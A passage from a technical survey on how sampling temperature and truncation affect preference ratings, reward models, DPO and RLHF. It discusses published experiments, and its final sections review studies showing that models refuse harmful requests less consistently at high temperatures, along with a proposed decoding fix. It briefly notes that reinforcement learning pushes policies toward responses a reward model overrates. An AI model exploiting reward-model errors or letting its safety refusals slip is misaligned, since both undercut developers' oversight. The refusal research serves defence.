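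Low temperatures may cause a different distortion by producing many near-copies of the same response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies can distort the standard way of fitting a reward model with a penalty on large scores. Adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores of other responses, even though it tells the developer almost nothing new about the raters.

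They illustrated this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. The team trained one reward model on an original dataset and another on a dataset with added near-duplicates. The first model gave romance the highest average score, while the second gave art the highest. When the team gave less weight to responses that resembled many others, the scores for the three topics hardly changed.

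Procaccia and colleagues caution that real answers to this prompt may not fall into such distinct categories, and that their case study doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They added the duplicates deliberately rather than by lowering the temperature, so it is only an inference that rating low-temperature samples would distort the scores in the same way.

### Outputs that the ratings could not include

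Everything so far concerns responses that could be sampled for rating. The ratings don't directly constrain the scores of any other responses. If each response's score could be set independently, the scores of those other responses could be anything.

Truncation easily creates this situation. In the three-token example, top-p at 0.9 allows only the first two tokens, whose combined probability is 0.9 at T=1. A 100-token response drawn at T=1 therefore stays inside the allowed set with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If a developer collects ratings with top-p 0.9 and deploys at T=1 without truncation, almost none of the responses users see could have appeared among the rated outputs.

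When the rated responses are sampled at T=1 and the deployed ones with top-p, responses like the deployed ones can appear in the ratings but are very rare. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons, or 130,000 responses if none appeared twice. If that many responses were drawn at T=1 from the three-token model, only three or four would consist entirely of tokens in the top-p set.

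A reward model has to generalize beyond the outputs it was trained on, and it may do this well. It usually starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text, good and bad, and it tends to give similar texts similar scores. A response with one unusual word closely resembles a rated response without it, and usually deserves a similar score. Procaccia and colleagues formalize this by assuming that a rater's opinions of two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them in a numerical representation of their content. But this assumption is weakest for errors that a single unlikely token can cause, such as a wrong digit in a dose of medicine, which barely changes the text but can make a good answer dangerous.

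*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on how far to trust this kind of generalization. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models on the same data by fine-tuning five times from each of five pretrained models that differed only in random seed. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

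The reward models agreed less on other outputs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those responses may have been nearly equal in quality. But the models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for moving away was weak. This suggests that the change in outputs caused part of the disagreement.

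Eisenstein and colleagues changed the policy's weights, not its sampling settings. Their disagreement figures may overstate the risk from a settings mismatch, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and a change of temperature doesn't. Their results still show that good accuracy on held-out ratings is weak evidence of accuracy on a different distribution, since 25 models with almost the same held-out accuracy extrapolated in different ways.

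### Predicted failures in each direction

If a developer collects ratings on outputs sampled at a low temperature and deploys at a high one, the reward model may give a fluent response with an invented name or a sudden change of topic nearly the same score as a response without these errors, because few of its training pairs contrasted the two.

The problem is more serious when the gap is larger. In the earlier calculation, about 5% of responses are garbled at T=0.7. A dataset of 65,000 comparisons would then include about 6,000 that compare a garbled response with a good one, which is probably enough for the reward model to learn that garbled text is bad. The risk is greater when truncation has removed all the errors from the rated outputs, or when the deployment temperature is high enough to cause new kinds of error.

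If the developer instead collects ratings on outputs sampled at a high temperature and deploys at a low one, the reward model will learn mostly coarse distinctions. In the three-response example, 73% of the comparisons between different responses involve garbled text when 40% of outputs are garbled, compared with 17% when 5% are. The reward model is therefore trained on far fewer comparisons between two good responses, which are most of what it has to judge at the lower temperature.

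If a reward model is trained on ratings of outputs sampled at high temperature, its training data will contain little of the repetition and blandness typical of very probable text. Raters almost always prefer a bland response to a garbled one, so bland responses may have a high average win rate in this data even if raters would find them dull next to another good response.

The Fisher-information calculation led to the opposite conclusion, that ratings of outputs sampled at T=1 are more useful for deployment at T=0.5 than ratings of outputs sampled at T=0.5. It assumed that the reward model could represent the raters' preferences exactly, so a penalty learned from coarse errors would be equally accurate for small ones. Without that assumption, as in the three-response example, the extra garbled text moves the scores of good responses in the wrong direction. Ratings of high-temperature outputs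 therefore help a developer whose reward model is nearly well specified, but can hurt one whose raters disagree in ways that a single score can't represent. The theory doesn't establish which situation is more common.

### Whether a pairwise preference model avoids the problem

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model. This model takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, so it doesn't need to give each response its own score. They describe such a model as "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data.

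In the three-response example they are right. A pairwise model can learn 55%, 99% and 80% as three separate preferences, and the share of garbled text doesn't affect any of them. Bradley-Terry has to fit all three preferences with only two independent score gaps, which causes the compromise.

But Munos and colleagues say this requires unlimited data and a model that can represent every preference perfectly. With limited data or an imperfect model, they acknowledge, the model's accuracy for a given pair depends on how much data the developer has collected near that pair.

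Having fewer comparisons makes the pairwise model's estimates less precise. Out of 10,000 randomly drawn pairs, about 475 compare B with C when C makes up 5% of outputs, and 2,400 do when it makes up 40%. The estimate that raters prefer B 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points with 475 comparisons and 0.8 with 2,400. The estimate is right on average at either setting, which is an advantage over a reward model that learns the wrong ranking. But if truncation removes C from the rated outputs, there are no comparisons with C to learn from, and the pairwise model has to extrapolate as a reward model does.

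The covariate-shift argument also applies to a pairwise model with limited capacity. If the model can't fit all the preferences at once, training minimizes its average error over the pairs in the training data, so its best weights depend on how often each pair occurs. Reading two responses together frees the model from having to give each one a single score, but doesn't remove any other limits of the network. Munos and colleagues expected pairwise models to be much less sensitive to the rating distribution in practice, but their summarization experiments compared training methods and did not test whether a preference model stays accurate when that distribution changes.

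A result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) supports the pairwise approach when raters disagree. The paper defines distortion as the best average satisfaction any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average satisfaction a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. The paper compares the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF with that of Nash learning, the method Munos and colleagues built on pairwise models. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses raters would prefer to those of any rival policy.

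The bounds depend on β, which measures how consistently raters choose the response they like better. For Nash learning, the worst-case distortion is about β/2, however the developer samples the pairs. For RLHF with a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently from one distribution, the RLHF distortion can be arbitrarily large even when β is fixed. This could matter for a developer who deploys at T=0 and has to get the second response from another source.

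Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, with a finite list of responses and an unlimited number of comparisons. In their main model, every response also has some chance of being rated, so the guarantee does not cover responses that truncation has excluded. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, which may be far from the typical one. Still, the result gives a reason to prefer pairwise models when a developer expects raters to disagree strongly and the settings to change.

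### Which outputs are most worth rating

Matching the rated outputs to the deployed ones removes the covariate shift, but it doesn't necessarily make each rating as informative as possible. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, worked out which pairs teach a model most, assuming that raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and that the model can represent their preferences. The information from a comparison depends on two things multiplied together:

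- **The uncertainty of the rater's choice.** If raters choose one response with probability p, this is p(1 − p), which is highest when the two responses are about equally good.
- **The difference between the responses, as the model represents them.** More precisely, it is how differently the two scores respond to a small change in the model's weights. It is close to zero if the responses are nearly identical.

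In the three-response example, p(1 − p) is 0.2475 when comparing A with B and 0.0099 when comparing A with C. On this factor alone, comparing the two good responses is 25 times as informative as comparing a good response with garbled text. The other factor is probably larger for the comparison with garbled text, which would narrow the gap.

Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs differ more, but it also makes their quality less equal, so comparisons between them become more one-sided. Lowering it has the opposite effects. The temperature that produces the most informative comparisons is probably somewhere in the middle, and there's no reason for it to be the one the developer uses at deployment.

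Feng and colleagues turned their analysis into a sampling method for DPO. Half the time, both responses in a pair come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version that exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes them. If h is the current policy's logits and h_ref those of the model before training, the two versions use the logits

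(1 + β)h − βh_ref and (1 − β)h + βh_ref

where β is DPO's setting for how closely the policy must stay to its starting point, and was 0.1 in their experiments. If the starting model gave all tokens equal logits, these versions would be the current policy sampled at T=0.91 and T=1.11. Real starting models do have preferences among tokens, so the method is not just a change of temperature, but it similarly spreads the two responses to either side of the policy.

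The team proved that, with this sampling and a suitable weighting of prompts, a step that reduces the DPO loss also improves the raters' true objective, up to a small error. It then tested a simplified version by training Llama-3.1-8B with a separate reward model in place of the raters. The table shows the final objective, which is the average reward minus 0.1 times the policy's divergence from its starting point. Higher is better. In iterative training, the team collected a large batch of preferences before each round, and in online training it collected new ones at every step.

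| Source of the two responses | Iterative training | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 from the current policy, by DPO's implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF did best in both iterative and online training, ahead of the method that samples only from the current policy. Pairing outputs from the current policy with outputs from the starting model came second in iterative training and last in online training, although that method also used a different loss. Departing from the current policy can help, depending on how the developer does it.

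The simulated raters were designed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment left out the kind of disagreement that reverses the ranking of A and B. With human raters, a developer who samples outputs to get more information from each rating might need fewer ratings but end up with a reward model that ranks deployed responses less accurately.

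## Experiments that change the settings of the training outputs

Several teams have varied how a model samples its training outputs and then measured how well the trained model performed. Moderate temperatures usually did best, and one team got worse results when it sampled training outputs at settings closer to those it used for evaluation. This evidence on settings mismatch is indirect because most of the teams trained with DPO and tested the resulting policy, not a separate reward model. Almost all of them also replaced human raters with an AI judge or a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for people.

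### Two effects of a higher temperature

Raising the temperature makes the two responses in a pair differ more in quality, so raters can tell more reliably which is better. If deployment uses a lower temperature, raising it for the rated outputs also makes both responses less like the text users receive. An experiment that changes only the temperature measures the combined effect.

In the three-token example, suppose each occurrence of the third token lowers a response's score by 0.2. Over 100 positions, the typical score gap between two responses (one standard deviation) is 0.85 at T=1 and 0.41 at T=0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the better response 70% of the time with the first gap and 60% with the second. But the third token appears ten times on average in responses at T=1, and only about twice in those at T=0.5.

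Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out which pairs matter most. Let r be the raters' true reward and r̂ the implicit reward that DPO learns. The error on a pair is

δ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)]

If V* is the best achievable value of the training objective and V_θ the value that the trained policy achieves, then

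V* − V_θ ≤ E[ δ(y, y′) ], with y drawn from the best possible policy and y′ from the trained one

Each error is therefore weighted by how often those two policies would generate that pair. The bound assumes that the trained policy samples at temperature 1. Sampling at a lower temperature in deployment would presumably give more weight to errors on highly probable responses.

### Temperatures for building preference pairs

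*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four sampling temperatures on Gemma-2-9B-it, an open-weight model from Google. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for length.

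| | T=0.5 | T=0.6 | T=0.7 | T=0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Reward margin | 0.0148 | 0.0153 | 0.0157 | 0.0162 |
| Average reward | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1497 |
| Consistency weight | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The reward margin is the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues argue that at low temperatures the responses are too similar, so the margin is small and the model learns too little. At high temperatures, they argue, the responses are less consistent with the policy, which also hurts training. The average reward barely changed, so average quality can't explain the pattern.

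The peak at 0.7 may be noise. A win rate near 72% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the whole range in the table is 1.8 points. All four models answered the same instructions, which makes the comparison more precise, but a second training run at each temperature could still change the order.

The consistency weight also doesn't measure whether two distributions match. It divides the policy's probability for each token by the average probability of a token sampled at T=1, and takes the geometric mean over the response. In the three-token example, long responses score about 0.89 when sampled at T=1 and about 1.10 when sampled at T=0.5. Text sampled at a lower temperature always scores higher, even if the developer deploys at T=1. The falling weights in the table mean that responses sampled at higher temperatures were less probable, not that they were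 further from the deployment distribution. The paper does not give the temperature at which the trained models answered the test instructions.

The results are also harder to interpret because every response began with four tokens from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The method was mainly meant to improve responses by giving them a better opening. In the main comparison, it reached 71.9% at T=0.6, while ordinary sampling from the policy reached 68.4% at T=0.8. In the table, the method reached only 70.6% at T=0.8, so the lower temperature may account for about 1.3 points of the 3.5-point difference.

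*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different peak. It trained Mistral-7B-it and Gemma2-2b-it with three rounds of DPO. A reward model labeled the pairs, and a judge based on Llama-3-70B compared the results. Lowering the temperature improved results down to about 1 for the Mistral model and 0.9 for the Gemma model, and worsened them below that. At still lower temperatures, repeated samples were almost identical, so they could not form useful pairs.

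The best temperature may depend on how many responses the developer samples. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* normally drew two responses per prompt for this kind of training. In another experiment with ten responses per prompt, Mistral-7B-it did best at 0.8, the lowest of the five temperatures tried. That experiment also used a different loss and reward model, so the number of responses may not explain the result.

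A simple calculation suggests that a developer who wants clearer pairs could draw more candidates at the deployment settings instead of raising the temperature. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of two responses are 1.13 standard deviations apart on average. The gap is 2.33 for five responses and 2.53 for six. On that assumption, adding a sixth response would have widened the margin in Wang and colleagues' experiment by about 9%, as much as raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 did. The match to deployment would still be imperfect, because the best and worst candidates are unusual responses.

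### Evidence on each effect separately

A mathematics experiment in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* comes close to isolating the second effect. The researchers trained Mathstral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and always used a correct answer as the chosen response. They compared four kinds of rejected response:

- a response to an unrelated prompt
- a response to a different GSM8K problem
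- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at T=1
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at T=0.7

Each kind produced a better model than the one before it. Because the correct answers were known, the labels were equally reliable at both temperatures and only the errors differed. The model learned more from the colder errors, which it is more likely to make. With human ratings of open-ended answers, the colder pairs would also have noisier labels, and the advantage might disappear.

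*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* includes a comparison that bears on the first effect. The researchers sampled six responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it with DPO on either the best and worst of the six or a random two, using ArmoRM scores to determine which response was better. By the calculation above, the average reward gap in random pairs is less than half that in best-and-worst pairs. Yet the model trained on random pairs had an average test reward of 0.180, compared with 0.176 for best-and-worst pairs and 0.152 before training. With REBEL, a method that learns from the size of the reward gap as well as its direction, best-and-worst pairs gave 0.181 and random pairs 0.178. Wider gaps therefore don't reliably produce a better model, although the researchers chose the best of several hyperparameter settings in each case and didn't repeat the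 training runs.

### Training outputs sampled hotter than evaluation outputs

In QRPO, the main method in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the starting model generates reference responses to each prompt before training, and a reward model scores them. A training response then receives a quantile reward, which is the share of reference responses that score no higher than it does.

The researchers sampled these references at T=1 without truncation but evaluated at T=0.6 or 0.7 with top-p 0.9. In early experiments, sampling the references with a lower temperature and a smaller top-p, which is closer to the evaluation settings, made the reference rewards less varied and the trained model's evaluation results worse. They give no figures for this.

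A likely reason is that the method separates good responses from very good ones less clearly when the references are colder. Suppose rewards at T=1 follow a normal distribution, and colder references have the same average but half the spread. A training response one standard deviation above the T=1 average beats 84% of the T=1 references, and a response two standard deviations above it beats 98%, a difference of about 14 points. Against the colder references, the figures are 98% and almost 100%, a difference of about 2 points.

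Colder references also break an assumption behind QRPO's normalizing constant. Most related methods cannot calculate this constant, but QRPO has an exact formula for it, β(exp(1/β) − 1), because the quantile rewards of the starting model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is no longer true if the references come from a colder distribution. These problems are specific to QRPO, so the advantage of T=1 in QRPO is weak evidence about how to sample responses for human raters.

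The trained models still did well at the lower-temperature evaluation settings. On AlpacaEval 2, which Wang and colleagues also used, the Llama model's length-corrected win rate rose from 18.1% to 50.6% after training on one dataset. For that dataset, the team used a single reference response per prompt, so each quantile reward was either 0 or 1.

Shi and colleagues used a larger temperature gap, sampling training pairs at T=0.7 and evaluating at T=0.1, but they kept both temperatures fixed and varied the policy that generated the pairs. They trained an Alpaca-7B model on prompts from Safe-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from Iterative-Prompt. Each dataset supplied 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. The table shows how often each model beat its own starting model after three rounds of training.

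| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. The mixed sampler builds its pairs much as PILAF does. It beats sampling only from the current policy by 2.4 points on the first dataset and by 0.9 on the second, where the difference is within the noise.

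Switching from the starting model to the current policy gained about 5 points on each dataset. All four methods used the same temperatures, so this gain is evidence about weight drift, and the experiment can't show how much the gap between T=0.7 and T=0.1 hurt performance. The same gold reward model was used to label the training pairs and to compute the final win rates, so the results would not reveal any errors it made on responses at T=0.1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores are not a sufficient evaluation.

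Their theory fits the earlier result that, for a well-specified model, sampling affects only the speed of learning. They assumed a short, fixed list of responses, Bradley-Terry preferences and exact gradients. After k training steps, the error on any pair is at most 0.588^k if the developer samples all responses equally often, and at most 0.611^(2^k − 1) with a mixed sampler. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. Both bounds go to zero, so both samplers lead to the same policy.

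Comparing results across papers is harder still because AlpacaEval doesn't specify sampling settings. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* points out that, for the same Llama 3 8B model, one team used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, while another tried several temperatures and reported results at T=0.9. Two published win rates can therefore differ because of the deployment settings alone.

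### Rollout temperature in reinforcement learning

Studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning also tend to favour fairly high training temperatures. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), early training was unstable with rollouts at T=0.6 and steadier at T=1.2, which also gave better accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. High temperatures also helped late in training by keeping the model's answers from becoming too alike. *Scaling Up RL* warns that these results may not hold for other models.

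*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that matching two temperatures can still give poor results if both are poorly chosen. In its experiments, a small student model wrote solutions, and a teacher model's token probabilities guided its training. Setting both models' temperatures to 1 gave the best final results on AIME 2024. Setting both to 0.8 gave worse results, and lowering only the teacher's to 0.2 made training unstable.

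The best temperature may also change as the model learns. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) proposes shifting it during training towards the temperatures most likely to have produced high-reward responses. None of these studies used ratings of responses, so they show how much a policy learns from varied outputs but not how accurate a reward model trained on them would be.

### The missing experiment

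A direct experiment would test every combination of rating temperature and deployment temperature. The developer would take one model with fixed weights and sample pairs of responses to the same prompts at, say, T=0.3, 0.7 and 1. People would rate an equal number of pairs at each temperature, and the developer would train several reward models on each set. The developer would then sample new pairs at all three temperatures, have people rate them, and test every reward model on all the new pairs.

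This gives a grid of nine accuracy figures, with a row for each rating temperature and a column for each deployment temperature. The useful comparisons are within a column, where all the reward models score the same pairs. Comparisons across columns would be misleading, because people agree less about responses that are more alike. If matching matters, the best reward model in each column should be the one trained on pairs sampled at that column's temperature. The model trained on pairs sampled at T=1 should do best in every column if higher-temperature pairs are simply better training data.

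The test ratings would be affordable for a large developer. Suppose two reward models disagree on 20% of the test pairs and differ in accuracy by 3 percentage points. With 2,000 rated pairs per column, the standard error would be about 1 point, small enough to detect that difference. Three columns would need 6,000 ratings, less than a tenth of the number Stiennon and colleagues used to train their final reward models. Most of the cost would be in the three training sets. Greedy decoding would need a different test, since it gives only one response per prompt.

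No published study appears to have run this grid. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) comes close for trained policies. It tested trained models on Reddit summaries at several temperatures. As the temperature fell, DPO's results improved and those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, got worse. The paper suggests that PPO did worse because it was trained at T=1. That would be a mismatch effect, but each method was trained at only one temperature, and the two methods differ in many other ways. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also varied only the deployment temperature.

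For reward models, the closest study is *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which trained reward models on existing preference pairs and had them choose among eight new responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the responses at T=0.8 with top-p 0.95, and two larger reward models judged the choices. This covers a single cell of the grid, without human judges. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) covers more of one row, because it tested fixed reward models on candidates sampled at several temperatures. The models picked correct answers less often as the temperature rose. The study did not train reward models on outputs from different temperatures, so it can't show whether training pairs sampled at higher temperatures would have prevented the decline.

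## Experiments that change the settings of a finished model

A simpler kind of experiment leaves the trained model alone and changes only the temperature or decoding rule used to generate its answers. In the published results, average reward peaked at a moderate temperature, the gap between two training methods depended on the test temperature, and refusals of harmful requests became less consistent as the temperature rose. This evidence on settings mismatch is indirect. The studies measured how much deployed behaviour changes, but none compared scores from the reward model used in training with human ratings at each temperature.

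### Reward at different temperatures

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* used several methods, including DPO, to train a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model on requests for help. A gold reward model labeled the training pairs and later scored the finished models' answers to held-out prompts. Average gold reward was highest at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, except that RSO, a form of DPO that trains on responses filtered by a reward model, did about as well at 1.0 as at 0.7. The two best methods beat DPO and RSO at every temperature, and the gap between those two was wider at lower temperatures.

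The paper's main description of its setup doesn't give the temperature of the training pairs. Even if it was 0.7, the peak would not show that matching helped, because a peak can arise without any error in the reward model. Suppose that temperature acted on a whole response at once. Average quality would then change with 1/T at the rate

d E[r] / d(1/T) = Cov( r, log p )

Here r is a response's true quality, p is its probability at T=1, and the average and covariance are over responses sampled at temperature T. Lowering the temperature helps as long as more probable responses tend to be better, and hurts once they tend to be worse. Sampling token by token follows a similar rule. A peak near 0.7 means the covariance changes sign near that temperature.

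The reward model doesn't appear in this formula. In the three-token example, if each occurrence of the third token lowers true quality by 0.2 points, a 100-token response loses 2.0 points on average at T=1 and 0.4 at T=0.5. A perfect reward model's scores would show the same difference, so a fall in quality at a higher temperature doesn't prove that the reward model misjudged the responses. Lower temperatures can reduce true quality too, as Google's warning about loops in Gemini 3 suggests.

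Stable behaviour doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate either. Average quality could be the same at two temperatures even if the reward model ranks individual responses much less accurately at one of them.

### Comparing training methods at several temperatures

A test at a single temperature can hide the benefit of a better reward model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train two policies, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model fitted by their own method.

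The method adds a second, more flexible preference model, which predicts which response raters would choose in freshly sampled pairs. These predictions make the fit less sensitive to which pairs the raters happened to see. The correction is unbiased only if the fresh pairs come from the same distribution as the rated ones, so sampling them at a different temperature could bias it.

The first row of the table shows how often a GPT judge preferred the policy trained with the new reward model. The other rows show results for a version of the method that trains the policy directly, as DPO does. They compare it with DPO and two variants designed to tolerate wrong labels, Dr. DPO and rDPO.

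| Comparison | T=0 | T=0.25 | T=0.5 | T=0.75 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model against standard, both with PPO | 48% | 60% | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| New direct method against DPO | 79% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 78% |
| New direct method against rDPO | 72% | 70% | 68% | 64% | 59% |
| New direct method against Dr. DPO | 64% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 53% |

A developer who tested only greedy output would conclude that the new reward model made no difference, but the same two policies differ clearly at T=1. If the judge made 500 comparisons at each temperature, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points. Chance would then be very unlikely to explain the jump from 48% to 60%, though it might explain the differences among the four higher temperatures.

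One possible reason is that greedy decoding produces only one response per prompt. Two policies can produce equally good greedy responses and still differ in the quality of their less probable ones. In that case, a company that deploys at T=0 gets no benefit from the improvement.

The direct method's lead over Dr. DPO nearly disappeared as the temperature rose, while its lead over DPO hardly changed, so its results don't follow the same pattern. The competing methods learned from the same preference data, so how that data was sampled can't explain why only one lead shrank. The results show that the test temperature matters, but they don't support a general rule about which temperature favours the better method.

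Ye and colleagues also compared the two reward models using GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The new reward model's win rate rose from 52% at T=0.25 to 77% at T=0.75. But the paper refers here to "training and testing temperatures", so the policies themselves may have differed between temperatures.

### Why studies of refusals disagree

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, partly through human ratings. Results from two 2024 benchmarks appear to conflict on whether temperature affects these refusals.

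In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models from the Qwen and LLaMA-2 families. They changed temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time and had another model judge whether each response was safe. Safety scores fell as temperature and top-p rose. They also fell at first as top-k rose, but then levelled off. Yuan and colleagues suggest that once the list of candidate tokens is long enough, the extra tokens are too improbable to matter much.

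The other benchmark consists of 440 unsafe requests. Its developers normally sampled responses at T=0.7, but they also ran six models with greedy decoding as a check. On average, the models fulfilled about 40% of the requests at T=0.7 and 41% under greedy decoding. Four models fulfilled slightly more requests under greedy decoding and two slightly fewer, with no difference larger than 5 percentage points.

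For the temperature tests, Yuan and colleagues used only requests that the model had answered safely under greedy decoding, so every model started with a perfect score that could only stay the same or fall. The other benchmark kept all its requests, including those that the model had fulfilled under greedy decoding, so changes in one direction could offset changes in the other.

Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 harmful requests under greedy decoding and fulfils the other 400. At a higher temperature, it fulfils 30 of the 600 it had refused and refuses 30 of the 400 it had fulfilled, so its overall refusal rate is still 60%. A test that includes only the original 600 refused requests would show a fall from 100% to 95%. That figure is correct for those requests, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests overall.

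Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found changes in individual decisions that may not show in an overall rate. Each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five decisions were not all the same on 5.1% of requests at T=0 and 23.6% at T=1. The differences at T=0 came from hardware rounding differences and inconsistency in the AI judge.

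However, full compliance across the four models was lowest at T=1, at 3.0%. Larsen cautions that the responses may simply have been less coherent at that temperature. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a related pattern. As temperature rose, the average failure rate changed little for most models, but the differences between requests grew.

Higher temperatures can increase the overall rate of unsafe responses. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), harmful output generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, especially above 0.8 on the harder of two tests.

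*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one OLMo model with top-p fixed at 0.9. In one set of results, between 3.0% and 3.9% of answers were unsafe at temperatures up to 1, compared with 8.3% at a temperature of 1.3. At 1.6, the model fulfilled none of the benchmark's 440 requests, but only because its text had broken down, so this result does not show an improvement in safety.

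### Refusals at high temperatures

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured refusals both ways on the same models. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 requests, about half of them harmful, and sampled ten responses to each at T=1, 1.5 and 2. Three AI judges voted on whether each response was a refusal.

Across the models and three sets of requests, between 94.0% and 99.7% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals at T=1, and between 84.0% and 97.9% did at T=2. The table shows these figures alongside the overall refusal rate on harmful requests.

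| Model and set of requests | Greedy refusals kept at T=2 | Harmful requests refused, greedy | Harmful requests refused, T=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B, XSTest | 94.5% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B, JailbreakBench | 97.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, WildJailbreak | 84.0% | 88.3% | 78.7% |

The first column also includes harmless requests that the models refused, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Even so, Gemma-4-E2B lost some of its greedy refusals on XSTest but refused slightly more of the harmful requests overall. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than 9% of its greedy refusals, but its overall refusal rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

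Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate on harmful requests was nearly 10 percentage points lower at T=2, so how requests were selected can't explain every reported decline. Incoherent text may account for part of the drop, because it counted as a failure to refuse and made up as much as 7% of this model's output on WildJailbreak.

The decoding rule also affects whether such a test is possible. In a pilot run with Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of responses were classified as incoherent at T=1.5 and almost all at T=2. To get enough coherent refusals to measure, Howard and colleagues switched that model to p-less sampling, a truncation rule that keeps text coherent at high temperatures.

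Temperature changed the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. Under greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests began with "I'm sorry, but I". On harmful requests that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T=1 to 47.3% at T=2. The share that did not refuse at all rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

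The change in wording could matter for a reward model even when refusal rates barely change. If ratings were collected under greedy decoding, nearly all of this model's rated refusals would be phrased the same way. The reward model would then have to extrapolate to the more varied refusals at T=2, and it might give a good refusal a low score because of its wording. Howard and colleagues did not test a reward model on these responses, so this is an inference from the change in wording.

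### Keeping the greedy refusal

Howard and colleagues propose a remedy called refusal-gated decoding, which uses greedy decoding for refusals and a higher temperature for everything else. The model begins a greedy response, and the software compares its opening with a list of known refusal openings. If the opening stops matching, the software discards the text and samples a new response at the higher temperature. If it continues to match, the software returns the greedy refusal.

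The check usually ends after a few tokens, so it increased the typical response time for requests that the model didn't refuse by only 2.2% to 4.3%. Of the requests that a model refused under greedy decoding, the share it also refused at T=2 rose from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged across models and sets of requests. At least 98.1% of the requests that a model did not refuse under greedy decoding still received an ordinary high-temperature sample.

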